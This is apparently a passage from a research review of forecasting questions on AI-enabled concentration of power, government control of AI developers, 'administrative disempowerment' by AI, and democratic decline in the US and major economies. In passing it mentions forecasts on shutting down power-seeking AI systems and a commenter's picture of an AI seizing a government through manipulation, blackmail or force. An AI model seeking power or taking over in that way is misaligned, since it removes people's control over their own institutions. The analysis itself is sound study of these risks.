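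The figure also misses some forms of concentrated control. A country could keep its elections and courts while one company ran most of its economy, and its population would still count as living in a democracy. If AI made a dictatorship far more repressive, the share would not change, because the people living there were already excluded.

### Who controls the developer

Whether a company gains this much power depends partly on whether its government lets it. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers the period before 2029. In November 2025, 80 forecasters put the probability at 20%. In June 2026, 111 forecasters put it at 23%, according to a sidebar to Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*

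The question on government control opened on 11 June 2025, one day before Metaculus announced a series on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, which sets off an intelligence explosion and an arms race between the United States and China. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) describes the series as a test of the scenario's claims through milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the two countries and "escalating government oversight". The question fits the last of these and probably belongs to the series, which had 16 questions in July 2026.

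Government control of an AI company can take very different forms. The Mantic market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates total from soft nationalization. One route to total nationalization is comprehensive control, as when most of four conditions hold: all staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves the executives, it owns and classifies all the research, and it is the only legal distributor of the company's products. Soft nationalization requires much less, since a company needs to meet only two of three categories, and permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority satisfy one of them. A government could also own part of a company without running it. A June 2026 Fortune article discusses the possibility of American taxpayers becoming shareholders in AI companies. Shares alone would give the government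 money and perhaps some votes, but not command of the AI systems.

Prediction markets give a similar or higher chance of control, but they have had very little trading. Mantic's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, which counts either ownership or control, showed 23% in September 2025 with nine traders. Octagon AI, a site with automated analyses of prediction markets, reported a price of 40% in June 2026 for a Kalshi contract on "operational control" before 2030. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, and in April the price had dropped nine points and recovered two days later. The extra year could explain part of the gap between 23% and 40%, but with so little money at stake, the gap may be mostly noise.

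Another Metaculus question asks what kind of organization the group that develops the first AGI will belong to. In October 2026, 97 forecasters put the chance that it would be part of a government project at 11%, and 129 put the chance that it would be part of a for-profit corporation at 87%. In December 2024, 69 forecasters gave a 12% chance on a version about a "nationalized organization" in Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*.

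In crowd forecasts, the US government has a 23% chance of taking control of an AI company before 2029, and a government project has an 11% chance of producing the first AGI. These forecasts are compatible if the government takes over a company that isn't in the lead, holds it only briefly, or directs it without making it part of a government project. The forecast for a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" is harder to reconcile with the 11%, because its median launch date was February 2028, more than two years before the median date for general AI. The 91 people who answered that question either expect someone else to reach AGI first, imagine a programme that pays private companies to do the work, or disagree with the 97 who gave 11%.

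*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, gives some support to the second possibility. Forecasters gave an average chance of 28% that a project led by the US government would build and acquire AIR-10, the study's label for a milestone in advanced AI. Subject-matter experts gave 40%. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. They gave 4% to a nationalized company and 3% to legal compulsion of a company. These last two are the closest to a government "taking control" of a company, but they make up about a fifth of the total. Most of the government-led futures in the study might therefore not count as control under the Metaculus question.

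If such a project succeeded, participants saw a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. This matters when reading the low forecasts for company power, because they leave out cases in which a government takes over the company. Suppose that an AI company has a 15% chance of acquiring the means to become a military power, and that its government takes it over in three out of five such cases. The forecast for the company would then be 6%, the same as the actual forecast in November 2025, but the chance that a government held those means would be higher, at 9%.

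## Will AI systems strip people of money, votes or movement by 2030?

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the term "administrative disempowerment" for AI systems cutting large numbers of people off from their money, the vote, travel, the internet, or housing and work. In 2023 it asked two small panels how likely this is by 2030, and it later posted the question on two forecasting platforms. The four groups' answers range from 8% to 37%.

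### Five ways to a Yes

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) lists five conditions, any one of which is enough for a Yes. It includes a real-world figure for comparison with most of them.

| Restriction by AI systems | Share affected | Minimum duration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen assets | 1% of a country's population, or assets worth 0.5% of its GDP | 1 year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
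| Voting | 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One national election | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
| Travel and movement | More than 3% of residents | 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Internet access | More than 10% of the population | 3 months | – |
| Housing or employment | More than 5% of citizens | 1 year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

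Some thresholds are much further from current practice than others. The No Fly List would have had to be about 120 times longer to cover 3% of Americans. But if each of the 800,000 British accounts had belonged to a different person, the freezes would have affected about 1.2% of the population, which is over the 1% threshold for frozen assets. The freezes would count if they lasted a year and an AI system was responsible. Except for voting, the thresholds can be met in any country, so in a country of 10,000 people, freezing the assets of 100 would reach the threshold.

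Ordinary fraud control could be enough for this question to resolve Yes. Suppose the banks in a country of 10 million share a fraud-detection model. It flags 120,000 customers, the banks freeze their accounts, and appeals take 14 months. On a plain reading, this is a Yes even if most of those customers were fraudsters. The answer is less clear if a clerk approves every freeze the model recommends, because the criteria have no rule for shared responsibility. They also don't define an AI system, so a program that applies fixed rules from the 1990s may or may not qualify.

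Election software that compares signatures on postal ballots and rejects the ones that don't match could meet the voting condition if it rejected enough of them. The threshold is 5% of all voting-age citizens, so at a turnout of 60% the software would have to reject one ballot in twelve. A president cancelling the election would not count, because no AI system would be responsible. Nothing that AI did to the ballots would count if the country had already ceased to be a liberal democracy.

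The travel condition covers losing necessary documents, such as driving licences. The question would therefore resolve Yes if a ministry's software suspended the licences of 4% of residents for three months over unpaid fines, even though those people could still take the train. It would not resolve Yes if a secret police force used AI to select 2% of residents for prison, because 2% is below the threshold and a prison sentence isn't obviously a travel ban.

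State censorship counts only if what it blocks is legal. An AI filter that blocks a legal messaging app for more than a tenth of the population counts after three months, but not if the government outlaws the app first. The criteria also have no start date, so someone could argue that automated censorship from before the question opened already meets them.

The housing and employment condition depends on what "legally" means. If it means "with the force of law", landlords' screening software that turned away 6% of citizens for a year wouldn't count, but a state risk score that barred 6% of citizens from teaching would.

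Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* has nearly the same criteria as the original study. In the study, an AI system that freezes assets must belong to, or work for, someone in the country concerned. The Manifold question omits this requirement, so a foreign hacking agent that locked people out of their bank accounts could count.

A commenter on Manifold objected that the criteria are far from what most people would understand by "administrative disempowerment", which to the commenter suggests an AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force. The objection is fair to the name, since a slow appeals process at a few banks could produce a Yes, and anyone who forecasts from the title alone will probably give too low a probability. It is weaker as a criticism of the question, because the researchers were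 looking for an early sign of danger, which has to be milder than a takeover.

### From an interview to a forecasting question

The question came out of interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the study defines as a fall in the population to below 5,000. They then named earlier events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change this probability a lot. McCaslin and colleagues call the result a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how each event affects the probability of the final outcome. They turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

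One interviewee proposed a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives in some administrative domain, for example by blacklisting them. The event also had to cause significant harm and be followed by an inadequate response, such as a bad workaround or security theatre. The final question requires neither the harm nor the inadequate response. McCaslin and colleagues say they sometimes removed conditions to make an event more probable, which also made the forecaster's job easier, and they may have done so here. The answer would therefore still be Yes if the banks in the fraud example apologised, compensated everyone and scrapped the model.

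Few questions on forecasting platforms cover events of this kind. The researchers sorted 265 existing AI questions, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, by topic. Harms from AI made up 7% of the topic labels, compared with 20% in the researchers' own set of questions.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

The researchers ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. In this study the other question was always human extinction from AI. Let q be a forecaster's current probability of extinction and c their probability of the earlier event. Let q₁ be their probability of extinction if the event happens, and q₀ their probability if it doesn't. Then

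value of information = c × D(q₁, q) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, q)

where

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from moving from q to p, if p is the right probability. It is zero when p equals q, so an event that would not change someone's extinction forecast has no value of information for them, however terrible they think the event is.

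The most valuable thing anyone could learn is whether extinction will happen. Learning this would be worth

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

This maximum is small for someone who is already nearly certain that humanity will survive. McCaslin and colleagues divide each person's value of information by that person's maximum to compare people fairly. A score of 0% means the forecaster thinks the question has no bearing on extinction, and 100% means they think the answer would settle whether humanity goes extinct.

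### The respondent behind the first place

Eight superforecasters answered the disempowerment question in July 2023, and their mean probability was 16%. The question's average score was 3.55% of the maximum, the highest of the eight questions with a 2030 deadline. Most of that average came from one forecaster, who gave the event a probability of 0.5% but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

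This person's chance of both the event and extinction is 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. Their total chance of extinction is 0.1%, so half of it runs through an event that they expect to happen one time in 200. If 2030 passed without the event, their extinction risk would fall by about half. In the formula, this gives

0.005 × D(0.10, 0.001) + 0.995 × D(0.0005, 0.001) ≈ 0.0020

The maximum for someone at 0.1% is about 0.0079, so the question is worth 25% of that to them, which matches the study's figure.

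The other seven must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, since (8 × 3.55% − 25%) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.5%. They thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but three of them would not change their extinction forecast at all if it happened, and one would lower it. On average, the group said the event would make extinction 13 times as likely. Without the one respondent who expected a hundredfold increase, that average falls to almost exactly 1, meaning no change.

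The outlier may still be right. McCaslin and colleagues considered whether the answer was a typo and concluded it was probably genuine. They kept it in the mean because, in such a small group, one unusual answer can represent a real faction in the wider population. However, two months earlier, in a quick round that allowed about a minute per question, the same person had valued the identically worded question at only 1.8% of the maximum. Across all the respondents and 2030 questions, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.03, so a different question could easily have ranked first in a third round. Even in the main survey, none of the differences between the questions' average scores was statistically significant.

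### Why the experts were more worried

Five experts put the probability at 37% on average. One of them gave it only a 5% chance and the other four averaged 45%, so replacing a single expert could have moved the result by eight points. The five came from a group of 11, each of whom answered a random selection of the questions. As a group, the 11 put the chance of human extinction from AI at 17%, compared with 0.25% among the superforecasters. The disempowerment question ranked first among the 2030 questions here too, at 1.26% of the maximum, and the experts thought the event would make extinction 1.9 times as likely.

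The gap between 16% and 37% can't be attributed to expertise. All the experts in the survey were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the comparison can't separate the effect of professional knowledge from that of general pessimism.

Commenting on a summary of the study, Will Aldred asked why the experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely. Such an event could suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had assumed, but it could also frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of event might not provoke a useful reaction or might be hard to recover from. In another of its projects, with many of the same people, the worried participants expected a lower risk of doom after warning shots that killed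 many people or caused major damage. The two results are consistent if governments are responsible for the administrative restrictions, because a government is unlikely to treat its own policy as an accident that calls for reform.

### The same question on two platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that larger crowds would add to these small samples. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions based on the study, opened on 12 August 2024. By January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters. Manifold's market on the question had five traders in December 2025, and its price and number of traders were the same as in the copy from March.

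| Group | Date | People | Probability | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, McCaslin and colleagues | July 2023 | 8 | 16% | Mean |
| Experts, McCaslin and colleagues | 2023 | 5 | 37% | Mean |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 16 | 7.9% | Median |
| Manifold | December 2025 | 5 | 34% | Market price |

The superforecasters' figure is twice the one on Metaculus, but the two groups may disagree very little. The study reports means, which a few high forecasts can raise well above the median. The middle half of the Metaculus forecasts ran from 3% to 23%. That range would fit a group in which the lowest four forecasters averaged 2%, the next four 5%, the next four 15% and the highest four 40%, and the group's mean would be 15.5%.

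The sampling error is also large. If the 16 forecasters were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about 3% to 23%, as wide as the middle half of the forecasts. That range includes the superforecasters' 16% but not the experts' 37% or the market's 34%. The market price deserves the least weight of the four estimates because total trading was only 65 mana, less than a tenth of what a new user gets for free.

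People may also differ about how the administrators will read the criteria. A forecaster might give the event a 10% chance on a strict reading and a 60% chance on a loose one that counts fraud control and censorship software. She should answer 15% if she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the administrators will use the loose reading, and 35% if she thinks the chance is even. This 20-point difference comes entirely from how she expects them to read the criteria, not from what she expects AI to do by 2030, and it is nearly as large as the gap between Metaculus and Manifold.

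Agreement between small samples doesn't prove much either. On Metaculus, the forecast for *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which is about systems that show power-seeking behaviour, was 70% with 12 forecasters in October 2024. The price on Manifold's question of the same name was 66% with eight traders in May 2025. But the superforecasters in the study had given 38% and the experts 54%.

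Small changes in a question's wording can affect a forecast more than the choice of crowd. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance of both AI killing over a million people by 2050 and the global response being ineffective. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), which takes the deaths as given and covers only the response, stood at 69% with 22 forecasters in December 2024.

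The platforms also have versions of the question that link disempowerment to extinction. In May 2026, prices on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* implied a 34% chance of extinction if the disempowerment event happens by 2030 and an 8% chance if it doesn't. Combined with the 34% chance of the event itself, these give an overall extinction risk of about 17%, the same as the experts' average. Only two people had traded, so the match may be a coincidence, or one of them may have known the study's numbers.

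Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk) ran a workshop on AI policy with five or six forecasters per question, and described the results as having "low to moderate resilience". That label reasonably fits the disempowerment forecasts too. Some people who thought about the question gave disempowerment a serious chance and others put it at 3% or less, but these forecasts can't establish whether a large and varied group would be closer to 8% or 37%.

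### Rising autocracy and the extinction yardstick

The study also had a question about declining institutions, including the spread of autocracy, but it barely affected anyone's view of extinction. The question resolves Yes if any of these happens by 2050: charitable giving by the richest 1% of Americans falls by at least 40% as a share of their income or wealth; the United States or the EU loses at least 10 points on an index of perceived corruption; or autocracies' share of the world's countries or population rises by at least 40% from its 2022 level.

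The superforecasters gave a 31% chance that AI systems will strip people of money, votes or movement by 2030, and on average their extinction forecasts would not change if this happened. The six experts who answered gave it a 43% chance and would lower their extinction forecasts slightly. The question scored about a quarter of one percent of the maximum with both groups. The researchers had expected little from it because they picked it at random from the bottom half of an earlier screening round to check that the screening worked.

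This is weak evidence about autocracy, because the question could resolve Yes from a fall in charitable giving alone. The population part of the third condition is also close to impossible to meet. The V-Dem Institute estimated that about 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2022, and a 40% increase would bring that to roughly 100%. The condition on the number of countries could be met, but the share of countries that are autocracies would have to rise from about half to about 70%.

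Another of the 75 questions came closer to AI-enabled autocracy. The interviewee had imagined powerful AI systems wrecking institutions such as democracies while people responded inadequately or didn't care. The final version requires that a system meeting a definition of AGI exist by 2030 and that one of several signs of decline appear, such as a net two million people, the population of one small country, moving from democratic to autocratic rule. AI doesn't have to have caused the decline. The question didn't make it into the main survey, so neither panel gave it more than a quick look.

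The study ranks questions by their relevance to extinction, so even a perfect question about AI and dictatorship could have scored badly. A permanent world dictatorship that leaves eight billion people alive counts as a No on the extinction question. If a forecaster believed that mass disempowerment by 2030 would double the chance of such a regime but leave the risk of extinction unchanged, the question about disempowerment would have zero value of information for her.

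## Will established democracies become dictatorships?

An AI-enabled dictatorship could begin in a single country, even one that has been a democracy for generations. Forecasting platforms have many questions about whether a democracy will fail, and the most detailed ones concern the United States. The US questions below don't mention AI and cover failure for any reason, so each probability is only an upper limit on the chance that AI causes that failure. In a 2026 survey, AI experts answered questions about what would happen to the largest economies if AI progress were rapid, but not about whether AI would be the cause.

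### Six criteria for an American dictatorship

The question *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?* began on Metaculus, and Manifold hosts a copy with the full text. It quotes Encyclopedia Britannica's definition of a dictatorship, in which one person or a small group has absolute power "without effective constitutional limitations". It resolves Yes if the United States meets two of these six criteria before 2100:

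1. The Constitution is out of force for more than 365 days.
2. Congress or the Supreme Court is out of operation for more than 365 days.
3. The president's term limits cease to apply, for any length of time.
4. The president gains the ability to pass laws without the consent of Congress.
5. Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates countries' freedom, classes the country as "Not Free", or the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of The Economist's parent company, classes it as an "Authoritarian Regime".
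6. The country becomes a one-party state according to Wikipedia.

A careful ruler could hold nearly all the power and meet only one of the question's criteria. Suppose a president uses AI systems to spy on judges and members of Congress, and blackmails enough of them to control both institutions. Congress keeps sitting and passes every law he wants, so he never needs to legislate alone. He leaves office on schedule and a loyal successor takes over. Opposition parties stay legal but lose every election because the elections are rigged. Freedom House would probably downgrade the country, but that would satisfy only one criterion, so the question would resolve No.

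Russia in 2008 came close to this. Freedom House rated it Not Free, but the constitution was in force, parliament was sitting and several parties held seats. Vladimir Putin complied with the limit on consecutive terms by becoming prime minister. Russia would have met only the criterion on ratings, unless the president's power to issue decrees counts as passing laws.

The question could also resolve Yes without a dictator. The United States had no formal limit on presidential terms until 1951. If it repealed the limit and Congress later let a wartime president make laws by decree for a few months, it would meet two criteria, even if free elections continued. The text is unclear on whether both criteria must hold at once. A repeal in 2040 and a few months of rule by decree in 2080 might be enough, even if the limit had been restored by then.

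Under the fine print, if the United States broke up, the question would stay open as long as one successor state had at least 75% of the former population. California has about 12% of Americans, so its departure would not close the question. A split into two equal halves apparently would, even if both halves became dictatorships, and the fine print has no rule for resolving the question in that case.

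On Manifold, the price was 27% with 13 traders in late April 2025. With 14 traders, it was 31% on 24 May and 26% on 2 November. Total trading grew from 271 to 293 mana over those six months, so just 22 mana of trading moved the price up four points and then down five. Manifold's price is also not a good guide to the community prediction on Metaculus. On administrative disempowerment, Manifold was at 34% and Metaculus was at 8%.

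Political scientists have estimated the probability of something closer to Britannica's definition. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of academics that has monitored American democracy since 2017, asked 568 of them which of four descriptions would best fit the United States in 2032. According to the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), they gave an average probability of 8% to the worst, a regime that voters can't remove and that no institution effectively restrains.

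An 8% chance over six years is about 1.4% a year, while Manifold's 26% by 2100 is about 0.4% a year. The political scientists' annual rate may be higher because they think the danger is concentrated in the next few years, and because their forecast didn't require two formal criteria to be met. But Bright Line Watch reports that its experts have tended to be too pessimistic, and it did not correct the 8% for this.

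### From 3% to 60% in the same month

Other questions depend on a single event or an outside index rather than a list of criteria. The forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* recorded the forecasts for several of them on 8 October 2025. A follow-up on the same forum, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), added forecasts from 5 March 2026.

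| Outcome | Platform | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump keeps executive power beyond 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| The EIU stops classing the United States as a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | 17% |
| Trump's second term is "the end of Democracy as we know it" | Manifold | 48% | 23% |
| V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term | Manifold | 39% | 60% |

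The two posts give the V-Dem forecast as the opposite probability, the chance that the United States is still a liberal democracy, which was 61% in October and 40% in March. Neither post gives the number of forecasters, but a commenter noted that the only Metaculus question above 3%, evidently the one on the EIU, had 33 forecasters.

In March 2026, forecasters put the chance that American democracy would fail at 3%, 17% or 60%, depending on the definition of failure. These forecasts are consistent because a country can lose its status as a liberal democracy and still have its president leave office on schedule.

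The question about Trump gets 3% because it is about one man. A successor who inherited an office without effective checks would not count, but a third term that Trump won fairly after a constitutional amendment presumably would. In the comments on the October post, a former top-ranked Manifold trader proposed asking whether Trump will be president on 1 March 2029 without such an amendment, since he did not consider a lawful third term undemocratic. Another commenter replied by citing the Enabling Act of 1933, in which the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The same trader suggested a market on whether at least four of ten named people would be in prison or murdered by the end of 2028. This would be easy to check, but its author would have to guess the victims in advance.

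The EIU question has a lower threshold than dictatorship. The EIU scores countries from 0 to 10 and classes those above 8 as full democracies, those above 6 as flawed democracies, those above 4 as hybrid regimes, and the rest as authoritarian. Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States* resolves Yes if any report published before 2030 classes the country as hybrid or authoritarian. Its price was 18% with 20 traders in mid-October 2025, up from 11% with 19 traders in Manifold's copy of 1 July.

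Forecasters expected the American Democracy Index score to fall, but mostly within the range for flawed democracies. In a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020), a sidebar shows a median forecast of 7.37 for the 2026 score, from 94 forecasters. The score would then have to drop almost 1.4 points in the next two annual reports for the country to fall out of the democratic categories before 2030. The same sidebar gives a 50% chance, from 38 forecasters, that the score drops below 7 by 2040. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index* showed a 30% chance, from 33 forecasters.

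Real-money traders also expected a modest decline. On 18 March 2026, Kalshi prices implied a 96% chance that the score would fall below 7.75 in some year from 2025 to 2028, and a 66% chance that it would fall below 7.50, according to PredictMarketCap's aggregator page *Will the US fall below 7.80 during the Trump Administration* (2026). A score of 7.50 is still 1.5 points above the hybrid class. A fall into that class looks more likely with a later deadline. Manifold's *Will the United States degrade into a 'Hybrid Regime'*, which runs to 2040, stood at 33% with 16 traders in September 2024, before Trump's re-election.

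V-Dem's liberal democracy class is the easiest of the three to fall out of, because it requires strong limits on the government as well as free elections. The United States fell by 0.18 between 2024 and 2025 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, and no other country fell as much. In its 2026 report, V-Dem removed the United States from the class for the first time in over 50 years. This matches a forecast in Vox's annual predictions, which gave a 60% chance that the country would lose the status in 2026 while remaining an electoral democracy.

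The Manifold question could still resolve either way, because it concerns the rating at the end of Trump's term. But the downgrade shows that the 60% was a poor measure of the risk of dictatorship. In July 2026, months after the downgrade, 55% of the political scientists in Bright Line Watch's survey thought the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power. Another 41% thought elections were tilted and checks weak, and 1% thought neither worked at all.

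Manifold's *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?* relies on judgement instead of an index. It requires a major event, such as a refusal to hand over power, that several major news organizations declare to be a fundamental ending of American democracy. The creator added that broken norms and illegal acts would not be enough. A trader who read only the title could easily have had a much lower threshold in mind.

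### Conflicting readings from October 2025

The two forum posts give different probabilities for four of the nine markets they both track. For 8 October 2025, the October post gives a 61% chance that the United States stays a liberal democracy, while the March post gives 69%. For the end of democracy, the October post gives 48% and the March post gives 26%. The posts differ by only one or two percentage points on the other two markets, which cover a third-term attempt and a civil war.

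The October figures are more likely to be right, because their author published them at the time, while the March post reconstructed its figures five months later. A commenter on the March post also objected that the end-of-democracy market had been in the 40s that day.

The disagreement affects the March post's main argument, which is that prediction markets hardly respond to democratic decline. That post reports a median change of 3 points across the nine markets, but the October post's figures give a median of 5 points, with two markets moving more than 20 points in opposite directions. Traders raised the probability that V-Dem would downgrade the United States from 39% to 60% and lowered the probability that democracy would end from 48% to 23%, so averaging the two changes would show almost no movement.

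The March post also compares the markets with expert opinion from the wrong period. It contrasts the markets' small changes between October and March with a 14-point fall in Bright Line Watch's expert rating of American democracy, but that fall, from 67 to 53 on a scale of 0 to 100, took place between November 2024 and April 2025. The rating then rose from 54 in September 2025 to 57 in February and March 2026. The EIU forecast fell from 25% to 17% over roughly the same months, so forecasters and political scientists both became slightly more optimistic.

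### The US Democracy Threat Index

Asking about many specific events and averaging the answers avoids the need to choose a single definition. Metaculus and Bright Line Watch did this with the US Democracy Threat Index. Metaculus had announced the index by mid-September 2025, but Bright Line Watch dates the launch to 11 December, the day before forecasts began to count towards a $10,000 prize pool.

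Bright Line Watch chose 39 events in six areas: electoral integrity, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, checks and balances, and the integrity of information. Forecasters estimate whether each event will happen in 2025–2026 and again whether it will happen in 2027–2028. As Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) explains, the index is the plain average of the probabilities:

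index = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₉) ÷ 39

The index for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. The March post gives a reading of 39.7. An index of 39% means that forecasters expect about 15 of the 39 events to happen, not that they see a 39% chance of dictatorship.

The index weights its components equally, so routine abuses count as much as emergencies. One component is whether at least ten people affiliated with the president will receive pardons or commutations. In August 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of this happening in 2027–2028 at 95%. Another is whether the president will suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, which experts, Metaculus and several AI forecasting systems put at 4% to 11%. If the habeas corpus forecast jumped from 10% to 90%, the index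 would rise by only about 2 points (0.8 ÷ 39), a quarter of its fall since late 2025.

Some components of the index could fall as a dictatorship took hold. Forecasters gave a 75% chance that a federal court would hold part of the executive branch in contempt in 2027–2028. Such a ruling would indicate lawbreaking, but also a court willing to confront the government. If a ruler controlled the judges, the chance might be close to zero. Losing candidates would also have less occasion to dispute results if the opposition never came close to winning. The index is therefore better at measuring conflict over democratic rules than at detecting a dictatorship that is already established.

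Bright Line Watch reports that by August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still counted for 2025–2026 had happened. Forecasters gave eight events at least a 75% chance of happening in 2027–2028, and all eight were among those 11, including White House orders to target the president's critics. Much of the index's level therefore comes from forecasters expecting recent events to happen again.

Most forecasters missed two events that had already happened. Metaculus gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post, although a former vice admiral had filed in January 2026 to run for Congress. It gave a 13% chance that a cabinet agency would award a $100 million benefit to a firm after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president, although the Department of Homeland Security had already awarded such a contract to the prison company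 GEO Group. The AI forecasting systems FutureSearch and Preseen pointed out the vice admiral's candidacy, and FutureSearch also pointed out the contract. Metaculus then resolved both questions Yes. A low forecast on the index can therefore mean that forecasters haven't checked the news rather than that they think the event is unlikely.

The component closest to unchecked power is whether the president or another official will direct federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order. For 2027–2028, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of this at 45%, while forecasts from the experts (after a correction for pessimism) and the AI systems ranged from 11% to 24%. Officials could give this instruction and still fail to block the court order. Bright Line Watch's experts gave a 43% chance that, if the instruction were given, the first court order affected would still not have been carried out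 by the inauguration in 2029. Using the Metaculus figure, the chance of successful defiance is 0.45 × 0.43, or about 19%. Using the lower forecasts, it is about 5% to 10%.

Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that the index depends on who chooses the events. Several questions mention payments through a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a form of corruption so far associated with Republicans. Even a fair-minded author writing in 2025 would have had that year's controversies in mind. Metaculus filled in the index for 2021–2024 by checking how many of the same events had happened then, so a lower score for those years may partly reflect the choice of questions. This bias affects comparisons between 2025–2026 and later periods less, because the list was fixed before anyone knew what the later controversies would be.

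Bright Line Watch's published list of events includes refusals to concede elections, interference with prosecutions and transfers of citizens to foreign prisons. None of the published wordings mentions AI. If a president used AI to make it easier to pick targets for prosecution, the index would capture the prosecutions but not the use of AI.

### What experts expect if AI progress is rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median forecast doesn't show much of either.

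The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the EIU would class as authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, were in that class at the time. The other eight were the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these results:

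| Group | No condition on AI | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | About two authoritarian economies | About 25% chance of four or more, 5% chance of five or more |
| Median superforecaster | About two authoritarian economies | Not reported |
| Public | Not reported | Not reported |

The institute's summary does not give the number of people who answered this question. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, while in the slow scenario it remains a capable assistant.

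A country's decline counts even if AI did not cause it. If a debt crisis brought a dictator to power in Italy during rapid AI progress, Italy would count. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts for rapid progress with forecasts that do not specify a pace, which already factor in the chance of rapid progress. Comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one would be cleaner. Even then, part of the gap might come from whatever had made progress rapid, such as weak regulation or an arms race between great powers, rather than from AI itself.

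The number could also change without any democracy failing. If the question counts whichever ten economies are largest in 2040, a fast-growing autocracy could replace Italy or Canada on the list. The institute describes the 25% as the chance that two of the current eight democracies backslide, so it seems to treat the list as largely fixed.

A 25% chance of two such failures is high. To count as authoritarian, a flawed democracy would have to fall through the whole hybrid class, from a score above 6 to 4 or below. If the eight countries had equal and independent chances of falling that far, each would need about a 12% chance to produce the 25% figure. The chance of at least one falling would then be 64%.

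For comparison, Democracy Without Borders reports that seven of the 167 countries in the EIU's index changed class in 2025, and only two moved down. At that rate, a typical country would have about a 16% chance of moving down over 14 years, usually by a single class. One year is too little data for a reliable rate, and 2025 was a better year than most. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) says scores stabilised after falling for eight years, with the United States as the "glaring exception". Still, the experts' figure implies that rapid AI progress would make severe decline in rich or powerful democracies far more common than it has been.

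Experts who gave higher forecasts argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, an early attempt to score countries by their vulnerability, argues that if AI replaces many workers, a government will depend less on taxing ordinary incomes, and citizens will lose some of their leverage over it.

The experts' forecasts don't show democracies falling in clusters, even though these causes would affect many countries at once. If each of the eight democracies had an independent 12% chance of falling, three or more would fall about 6% of the time, very close to the experts' 5%. If most of the risk came from a shared cause, the chance of three or more should be closer to the 25% chance of two or more. The experts may think that only two or three of the eight are vulnerable. But the institute reports medians,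 which may not match any one expert's full forecast, so the pattern could also result from combining many different views.

The overall probability also depends on the chance of rapid progress. An earlier LEAP survey asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, which doesn't directly give that chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) prompted a correction by presenting the answer as a probability. If the chance of rapid progress were 20%, rapid futures would add 5 percentage points to the overall chance of four or more authoritarian economies, and if it were 50%, they would add 12.5 points.

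## Questions on coups, and the missing question on AI-enabled coups

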